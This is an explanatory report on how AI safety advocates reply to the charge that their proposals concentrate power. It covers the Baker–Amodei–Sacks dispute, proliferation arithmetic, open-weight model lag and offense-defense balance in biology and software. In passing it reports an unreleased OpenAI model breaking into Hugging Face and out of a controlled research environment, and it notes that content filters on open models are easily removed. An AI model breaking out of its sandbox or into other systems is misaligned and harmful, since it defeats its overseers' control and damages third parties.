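# How AI safety advocates answer the charge that their proposals concentrate power

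## The charge and the kinds of reply

AI safety advocates are people and groups who favor binding rules on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems because they think those systems could cause catastrophes. They include academics, nonprofit organizations and the heads of some AI companies. Their opponents often object that such rules would give control of AI to a few companies, the state, or both. Opponents have made this objection, the concentration charge, to proposals for AI regulation since at least 2023, and advocates have developed a set of replies.

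Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains a model by adjusting an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, and whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a service such as ChatGPT. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model.

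Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many rules apply only above a certain level of training compute, called a coverage threshold; others base the threshold on revenue or spending. All three are indirect measures of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points out that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a training compute threshold may quickly become outdated.

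Advocates worry about catastrophic misuse of AI, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with a model's help. They also worry about catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

Advocates have proposed rules of very different strength, and people on both sides confuse them. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. The 2023 white paper "Frontier AI Regulation", which many critics still have in mind, discussed licenses of this sort. Under mandatory testing, an evaluator examines the model before release, and an authority can block the release if the model fails. Transparency rules require the developer to publish its safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but not to get permission for a release. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is a transparency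 law. Licensing and mandatory testing are more alike than they sound. A developer subject to testing may release its model unless the authority blocks it, whereas a license applicant must wait for approval, but slow enough testing can leave the developer waiting for approval too.

### The exchange between Baker and Amodei

In August 2026, a dispute that began on a podcast covered most of the argument about this charge. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him about a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei had supposedly said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

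Baker thanked an Anthropic employee for correcting the record, then turned to what he saw as the larger issue. If AI is dangerous, he wrote, the choice is between using regulation to concentrate it among "a chosen few companies and politicians" and distributing it widely. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) gives his full reply in Chinese translation. Baker grants there that both sides have reasonable arguments and that Amodei argues in good faith. He still prefers distribution because the more AI systems exist, the better the odds that one shares his values. He also cites an incident in July in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, by his account, only an open-source model could deal with the attack. Finally, he cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had written in *The Wall Street Journal* that hoping for a benevolent "absolute power"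 has not historically "led to safe or positive outcomes". Reece (2026) quotes the passage and adds that Meta itself concentrated a great deal of power on the web.

Amodei called Baker's pair of options "a false choice". His post contains at least seven separate replies:

- Whether regulation concentrates power depends on what the regulation consists of. The equation of regulation with capture and capture with concentration is, to him, a Silicon Valley shorthand.
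- Fair institutions decentralize power. Courts can feel stuffy and elitist, but they protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.
- The laws in question exempt smaller companies. He puts the SB 53 cutoff at $500 million. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a lower one, to which Anthropic objected.
- Anthropic asks for stricter tests on frontier models than on others, and for a slowdown that binds only the very best models. Both would cost the leading companies and help the companies catching up with them.
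- AI tends to concentrate power for structural reasons that have nothing to do with regulation. He has in mind the scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve as developers put more resources into them.
- Open-weight models help with this only in part, because they shift power toward whoever owns the most chips.
- The right rules can deal with cyber, biological and alignment risks, constrain the frontier companies, and leave room for open-weight models, all at the same time.

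Two days later David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and co-chair of the US president's council of science and technology advisers, answered with nine points. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies think it "too powerful to centralize". He compared a testing agency to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted similar delays for models. Sacks also complained of a straw man. He said that critics had never opposed all regulation, only an industry's use of rules to wall itself off, according to *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

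### Three claims inside the charge

Baker and Sacks are on the same side, but their accusations differ slightly. The concentration charge combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

*Rules entrench the leading companies.* The basic mechanism is fixed cost. A company with billions in revenue can pay for a compliance department and months of testing, but a startup may not be able to. Licensing adds another barrier for newcomers, since the incumbents are already in the market. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 of an "oligopoly" that would control AI policy together with the government, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* The political side of this process is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends its regulator or its rules to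 its own advantage. In Sacks's account, which he took from the economist George Stigler, the industry has money and a concentrated interest in the outcome, while the public's interest is spread thin and poorly organized, so the industry ends up steering the rules.

*Rules empower the state.* Critics worry about officials deciding which models may exist, and about the surveillance they would need to enforce those decisions. Dean Ball, a co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin that the wrong regulations, adopted too early, could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. This claim is in slight tension with the first, because a regulator strong enough to push the leading companies around is not one that they have captured. Baker, who refers to "companies and politicians", gets around this by supposing that the two would share control.

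*The advocates' motives are commercial.* The best-known version of this claim is in Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z. He borrowed a story about Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists supported a ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. He says the bootleggers usually win and get protection from competition, while the Baptists wonder what went wrong. He considers anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" a probable bootlegger, which includes nonprofit researchers as well as company heads. Sacks makes the accusation directly against Anthropic, while Baker does not make it.

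People on both sides tend to overestimate what the claim about motives proves. A company can lobby for a sound rule out of self-interest, and a sincere campaigner can lobby for a rule that produces a cartel. Andreessen's account depends on the second possibility, since the campaigners he calls Baptists are sincere.

Investors are not the only ones who make the charge. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model for years, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is a defense against control by oligarchs. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that keeping powerful systems away from bad actors is "critical", but objects that the safety debate has focused on misuse and neglected the question of who gets to build and decide.

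### Howard's argument from unequal access

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is probably the strongest statement of the charge. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, began the essay as a critical review of the "Frontier AI Regulation" white paper. If AI progress levels off, he argues, the proposed rules are at worst unnecessary, some company captures a fairly valuable market, and "we can live with it". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the case the rules are meant for, he thinks the rules could wreck society.

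The argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to restrict people to a narrow service built on top of the model. But full access to a model gives far more power than restricted access. People who hold the weights can retrain the model for new tasks, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows over time.

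Howard argues that if only some people have full access to AI models, everyone else who wants power will try to get it. Large firms and governments can train their own models, for about $100 million at 2023 prices. Thieves can copy the weights, and ambitious people can take jobs at the companies that own the models or the departments that regulate them. The restrictions therefore keep the technology from nearly everyone except dangerous people. Howard thinks enforcement makes matters worse, because volunteers can pool home computers over the internet to train a model, and a government determined to prevent this would have to monitor everyone's machines. A licensing board with the final say would be, in his words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and he doubts that a society could reverse the arrangement later.

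This charge is hard to answer because Howard can make it without denying that AI is dangerous. He accepts the advocates' premise that AI may become enormously powerful. The more powerful AI is assumed to be, the worse it looks to leave that power with a few people, so advocates cannot reply simply by describing the power again.

Parts of the essay are weaker. Howard starts from the goal of guaranteeing against misuse, but a regulator who wants only to make misuse rarer, as with cars, has more options than he allows. He also maintains that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. He would therefore regulate risky applications and require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, but leave training alone. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument somewhat, because the OpenAI models, as Kahn describes it, broke out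 of a controlled research environment, where a rule about commercial applications would not have applied. Howard also argued that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%, which looks much too low in 2026. His central point about unequal access does not depend on this forecast or on his claim that development is harmless.

### Company leaders and independents

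Advocates answer the charge differently, partly because they want different rules. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government require tests of frontier models before deployment and have the power to stop a risky one. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested an independent body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Both men run companies that would keep building frontier models under the rules they recommend.

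Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, has no frontier product to protect. He is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and he leads a nonprofit research organization. Some independent advocates also want limits that would restrict the leading companies most. The campaign Keep The Future Human favors caps on compute that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and expects that startups would still have plenty of room to work on smaller systems.

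Others want regulation but distrust the executives who ask for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can turn AI development into a race to the bottom. He then notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. An argument that Anthropic's preferred rules would hurt Anthropic is irrelevant to Bengio's case, and Bengio's independence is no reason to trust Amodei.

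### Three families of reply

The replies are easiest to sort by how much of the charge they concede.

Some advocates argue that *the alternative is more dangerous*. They can admit that rules concentrate some control and still prefer them for any of several reasons: wide distribution would spread dangerous capabilities to many independent actors (proliferation), it might help attackers more than defenders, many misaligned systems are no safer than one, or some disasters are permanent. This kind of reply hardly appears in Amodei's post, which mentions the risks in half a sentence. To succeed, advocates who use it have to show that releasing a model adds harm beyond what people could already do without it (its marginal risk), and that the rules would hold the capability back despite theft and foreign developers. They also have to answer Howard's challenge by showing that the danger they avert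 is greater than the danger of leaving the technology with a few, which they can't do just by listing possible misuses.

Other replies deny that the rules cause the concentration. One is that AI concentrates power even without them. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) worries that concentration may be the "default path" because better AI takes ever larger data centers, which few can afford. Even Howard agrees with much of this, listing Google's data, its chips and the use of AI to improve AI as centralizing forces in their own right. The disagreement is therefore about how much a given rule adds. Advocates need to compare outcomes with and without the rule, because showing that power would have concentrated anyway is not enough if the rule makes it concentrate faster or more completely.

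The other version of the reply is that the rules cover only a handful of developers. This requires thresholds that continue to exclude small companies as technology and costs change. Kahn defends the general idea by pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though large chains probably find compliance easier. The example shows that rules and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry where new companies must pay for a data center.

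In the most ambitious replies, advocates argue that *good institutions disperse power*, so regulation is part of the remedy. Amodei's comparison with the courts is one such reply. These advocates have to point to an actual institution, or a credible design for one, that can stay independent both of the richest firms it regulates and of a government that might want to use it. Outsiders must also be able to see and contest its decisions. Eran Shir, the founder of the technology company Nexar, gave a concrete version of this demand in a comment during the August exchange, which 瓦砾村夫 translates. He said he would take Amodei's case much more seriously if Anthropic's share prospectus gave a public committee of experts and representatives the power to decide what happens to the company's models, but he doubted that it would.

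None of the three kinds of reply directly addresses the accusation about motives, although advocates who run companies often point to the burdens their proposals would place on them.

The first two families of reply also conflict. Preventing the dangers of wide access requires restricting someone's access, so rules that barely restrict anyone can hardly prevent much danger. Advocates who use both replies have to say whose access they would limit. Amodei draws the line near the frontier. He supports testing open-weight models as they approach it, and in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". This position leaves most open models unrestricted, but it does not remove Howard's objection, which was always about the models above the line.

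## The spread of dangerous capabilities as the greater threat

Some advocates accept that their rules would leave the most dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, and argue that many hands would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

- Some capabilities, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid, could let whoever has them cause mass harm.
- The more people have such a capability, the likelier it is that one of them will misuse it.
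- A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them.
- Governments can watch a few holders, but not thousands.

The premise about watching matters most for the concentration charge, since a small group that nobody watches is what the critics fear.

### From nuclear weapons to model weights

The general form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and gray ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some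 metal and two sheets of glass, he expects that a ban on physics research would not have kept the secret for long and many cities would have been lost.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

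A technology doesn't have to be easy to use to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to AI in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They granted that open-source release had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme dangers. But they recommended that some models they expected soon not be open-sourced, "at least not initially". Their main reason was that open-source release removes the developer's controls. People who run a model on their own machines can, unobserved, remove its content filter, which for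 the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting one line of code. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose, to restore abilities the developer had suppressed, again without anyone seeing. Independent advocates still take this position. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

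An open release also has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. A company that sells access to a model can suspend accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. After an open release, it can publish a safer version, but the people it worries about will keep the old one. This favors waiting when the danger is uncertain, because a developer who withholds a model this year can still release it next year.

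The danger from released model weights may be temporary, even though the release is permanent. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and then closing when somebody develops an affordable protection. Seger and colleagues likewise expect that some models too risky to release at first will become safe to release later, as society grows more resilient.

### The arithmetic of many holders

If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1%, that yearly chance is about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with 1,000.

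When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. A million holders with a one-in-a-million chance each are therefore as dangerous as 1,000 holders with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

Nobody has measured *p*, and 0.1% is only an illustration. The calculation is useful for showing how risk grows with the number of holders, and even this depends heavily on the assumptions:

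| Assumption | 5 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent holders, 0.1% each | 0.5% | 63% |
| A 10% chance that the capability works at all; if it does, 1% each | 0.5% | 10% |
| All 5 can use the capability, but only 20 of the 1,000 can | 0.5% | 2% |
| All holders act together or not at all | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The most realistic form of dependence is probably that the capability may not work for any of the holders. If a model's instructions for a weapon contain a fatal mistake, for example, all 1,000 holders fail together. With this dependence, each holder's average chance is still 0.1%, but spreading the capability multiplies the risk by about 20 instead of more than 100.

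Attacks can also depend on one another through copycats. Bostrom notes that after one attack, the idea would be on everyone's mind. Copycats don't change the chance of a first attack, but they increase the number that follow. This matters a great deal for a weapon that destroys one city at a time, and much less for a pathogen that needs only one release.

The risk falls even further if most people who have the capability can't use it. Seger and colleagues concede that relatively few people have the skills and computing power to run and modify a highly capable model, but they expect the number to grow. They estimate that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, whereas anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Besides skill with models, a would-be poisoner also needs materials and a laboratory.

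Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know, to within several orders of magnitude, how destructive such a technology would be, and so how few users would be enough to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who hold the technology would achieve little. A restriction would have to cut that number by a factor of hundreds or thousands to make much difference. The proliferation argument is therefore strongest as a case for the restrictions that concentrate control most, which is awkward for moderate proposals.

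### How capabilities spread without a release

Even if no developer published any weights, dangerous capabilities would reach more people over time, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall to cheaper hardware and to algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result.

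Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of rising compute efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders' models improve too. If a dangerous capability appears at a certain level of performance, the largest investors reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then the largest investors have more capable models. Their lead may shrink if performance hits a ceiling, or grow if they raise their budgets faster than others and keep their algorithms secret, as Pilz and colleagues observed them doing.

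This model partly supports the advocates' position. If the worst dangers appear first at a handful of companies, a government can find them by supervising only those companies, at least for a while.

How quickly dangerous capabilities spread depends on how fast the compute needed to train models that have them falls. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they measured how capability rose with training compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same. They credited the rest of the progress at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, with a plausible range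 from no fall to fiftyfold. Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20, which they regard with some suspicion, while the two older generations imply 4 or 5. Earlier work on language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Better hardware also makes training cheaper. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold to sixfold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run, roughly the reported price of GPT-4 in 2023, to between $13 million and $26 million after one year and between $200,000 and $1.7 million after three.

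*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a government that wants to detect the training of a fixed capability must monitor more and more computing power over time, a consequence that advocates don't often publicize. A regulator who begins with a few giant data centers would eventually have to supervise university clusters and small companies. This is close to Howard's prediction about monitoring everyone's machines.

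People who want a capability rarely have to wait for training costs to fall this far, because other developers publish comparable weights first. In the latest measurement, from October 16, 2026, *Open-weight models* by the research organization Epoch AI shows that the best open-weight model on cyberattack skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a July gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organizations used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened since July.

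In general ability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if catching up means outscoring the closed model. The true lag is probably longer, because open models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, without a data center, matched the frontier within a year.

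### If the danger already exists

Many critics of restriction answer that releasing a model often adds little to what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technologies. They found that this risk was low in some cases, and that there was too little research to judge it for threats such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. They also list the wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models, so in their view restriction would give up a definite benefit for an uncertain reduction in risk.

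The research is still limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives.

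Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared their harmful capabilities with those of existing models. It gave this comparison extra weight in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) because it would have few ways to intervene after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that evidence, withholding gpt-oss would have done very little to limit access to dangerous capabilities.

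Advocates have a good answer to this, though it doesn't justify every restriction. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up to a substantial total even if the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable. If ten releases each add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe, together they add a full point, which nobody ever decided to accept. The choice of baseline matters too. A capability offered only through a closed service that monitors its users and bans some of them isn't available in the same sense as a file on a terrorist's laptop, so an open model that merely matches the service can still add risk.

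The objection succeeds against restricting models that match other open models, but it is much weaker against restricting the first open model with a new and dangerous capability, because nothing comparable is already available.

### Theft and leaks

Howard argued that a restriction thieves can get around may only keep the weights from honest people. Seger and colleagues themselves expect frequent leaks, since a large model's weights fit in a file that is easy to copy and share. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a week later the weights were on the public internet. Other developers can also copy much of a model without stealing the file, by training their own model on its outputs. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that this technique, called distillation, can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American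 frontier.

The risk added by a theft depends on whether the thief shares the model. A government that steals a model has every reason to keep it secret, so the theft may increase the number of holders from five to six. In the illustrative calculation, this raises the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.6%. The LLaMA leak was far worse in this respect because it had the same effect as a release. Advocates who rely on restriction therefore need strong security at every company that holds a dangerous model, because a single careless company would be enough to defeat the policy.

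Theft also tends to speed up a spread that would have happened anyway. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but according to the historian David Holloway, whom Bostrom cites, the Soviets would have built one without them within another year or two.

### Misuse by the few

The calculation with five and 1,000 holders rests on the unstated assumption that a large company or a state is no more dangerous than a random member of the public. If each of the five had a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 9.6%, about the same as for 100 holders at 0.1% each. The catastrophes may also differ in kind. An individual might use a dangerous model to release a pathogen, but could hardly use one to take over a country.

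Besides technologies that put mass destruction within reach of individuals, Bostrom describes ones that give powerful actors a strong incentive to cause it, such as a weapon that lets whichever side strikes first win a nuclear war. Keeping such a technology in few hands doesn't solve the problem. Amodei goes further in his statement on open weights. He worries about misuse of widely available models, but he worries more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret, whose weights nobody outside the state ever sees.

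To defend restriction against this objection, advocates have to show that someone can oversee the few who keep access to dangerous capabilities. Seger and colleagues suggest modest measures: staged releases, access for outside researchers and auditors, liability, and perhaps licensing. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a general solution for the worst technologies would take extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device that streams video and sound to monitoring stations, at a cost of less than 1% of world GDP if the price falls to about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the potential downsides of such powers, and that this doesn't mean the objections are weak. Advocates can agree with him about the danger and still reject his solution, but they are then accepting partial protection.

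### What a delay is worth

Restricting a capability delays its spread but probably can't prevent it, because training gets cheaper and other people rediscover what the first developer kept secret. Pilz and colleagues write that full control of the spread may "remain an elusive goal" even with global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

Regulation accounts for little of the present delay of several months. American companies keep their best models closed largely by choice, and the open models that follow them most closely come from China. The Next Web reported that, as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models didn't cover open ones. An American ban on releasing weights would therefore add little to the delay by itself, and Amodei concedes that even the testing he proposes would work only if it were global and included China.

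If every country did withhold the weights of a dangerous model, the delay could be much longer. A group with a hundredth of the original developer's budget would have to train its own model. If costs fall by a factor of four to eight a year, as the estimates above imply, the group would need two to three and a half years to catch up. Distillation or theft would shorten that time, and secrecy about algorithms would lengthen it.

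The value of those years depends on how defenders use them. AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for people who protect computer networks. Pilz and colleagues recommend sharing information with governments, controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA before a capability spreads. If such measures cut each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe by nine tenths, the yearly risk with 1,000 holders would drop from 63% to about 10%. If defenders did nothing, the risk would return to 63% as soon as the delay ended, although everyone would have been safer until then.

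Six months may be long enough to repair much vulnerable software, but not to prepare for a new pathogen if defense takes several years, as Amodei expects. A worldwide restriction might provide that much time, but only a few holders would have the capability while it lasted. That makes the phrase "at least not initially" important. Someone has to decide when the defenses are good enough, and the companies that hold the model would have a commercial reason to say "not yet".

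## Offense and defense in biology and software

When a dangerous capability spreads, defenders get it as well as attackers. The calculation with 1,000 holders included only the attackers, and critics of restriction think the defenders often outweigh them. Advocates reply that this depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

Scholars of international relations first used the term "offense-defense balance" for wars over territory. A common measure is the ratio of costs. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and the actors involved. So nobody can say whether AI favors offense without naming the attack and the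 target. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether asking which side has the advantage is useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. But a government deciding whether to permit a release needs at least a rough answer, because the release will help both attackers and defenders.

### What happens when both sides invest more

AI lets attackers and defenders do more of what they already do, such as searching software for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of this search. Suppose a program contains *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

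If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine usable ones on average. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker again has nine, and if both find all 100, it has none. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where attackers can break through gaps in the defensive line until the defender has enough troops to fill them.

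The pattern holds under two conditions. The defender must be able to stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and it must be able to cover every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to cover every approach to a ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so advocates can't cite their model as proof that biology favors offense.

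Even for software, the model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find the same flaws more often, which favors the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result at high levels of investment is useful only if companies invest in defense.

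### Publishing knowledge that both sides can use

The dispute over open-weight models resembles one in 2019 over GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt and published a version to show that withholding it was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that the dangers were a reason for openness, since researchers need the tools to guard against misuse.

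Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace these arguments to computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. They ask when the same practice would be safe elsewhere. Attackers gain from a publication only if they could not have got the knowledge otherwise and can apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it.

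Publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders only if they didn't already have it, an effective remedy exists, and they can get that remedy to everyone who needs it at a tolerable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions, but other weaknesses don't. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it wouldn't have helped either country build bunkers.

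Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and say researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

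Their framework covers only security. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, including greater civilian control of science and outsiders' ability to hold laboratories accountable. People who make the concentration charge care most about those benefits, so showing that a release would harm security doesn't settle whether to restrict it.

### Biology and software compared

| Factor | Biology | Software |
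|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack | Laboratory, materials and manual skill, which AI supplies only in part | A computer and expertise, much of which AI can supply |
| Time to build a defense | Usually months to years for a vaccine or drug; none exists for some viruses | Days to weeks for most known flaws |
| Time to deploy it | Months or years, person by person | Minutes with automatic updates, much longer for neglected systems |
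| Ability to patch | Partial, since vaccines and treatments rarely remove the threat | Usually complete for a given flaw, but new code brings new flaws |
| Worst-case damage | A pandemic that could kill a large part of humanity | Failure of essential services for very many people, usually repairable |

Biology looks worse for defenders than software on every row except the first. A pathogen copies itself after one release, and defenders can't update people's immune systems overnight. A lead in AI may also be worth less to defenders in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, though a single study is weak support for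 a premise that advocates rely on so heavily.

The critics' case is strongest in the first row. If most would-be attackers fail in the laboratory whatever a chatbot tells them, giving them the chatbot adds little danger. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to measure how much AI helps.

### Evidence on AI and biological skill

AI helps a lot on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a human reference score of 21.1%, from experts answering the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images. Frontier models had outscored experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting by 2025.

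Access to a model also raises novices' scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate and beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best performance the models could give.

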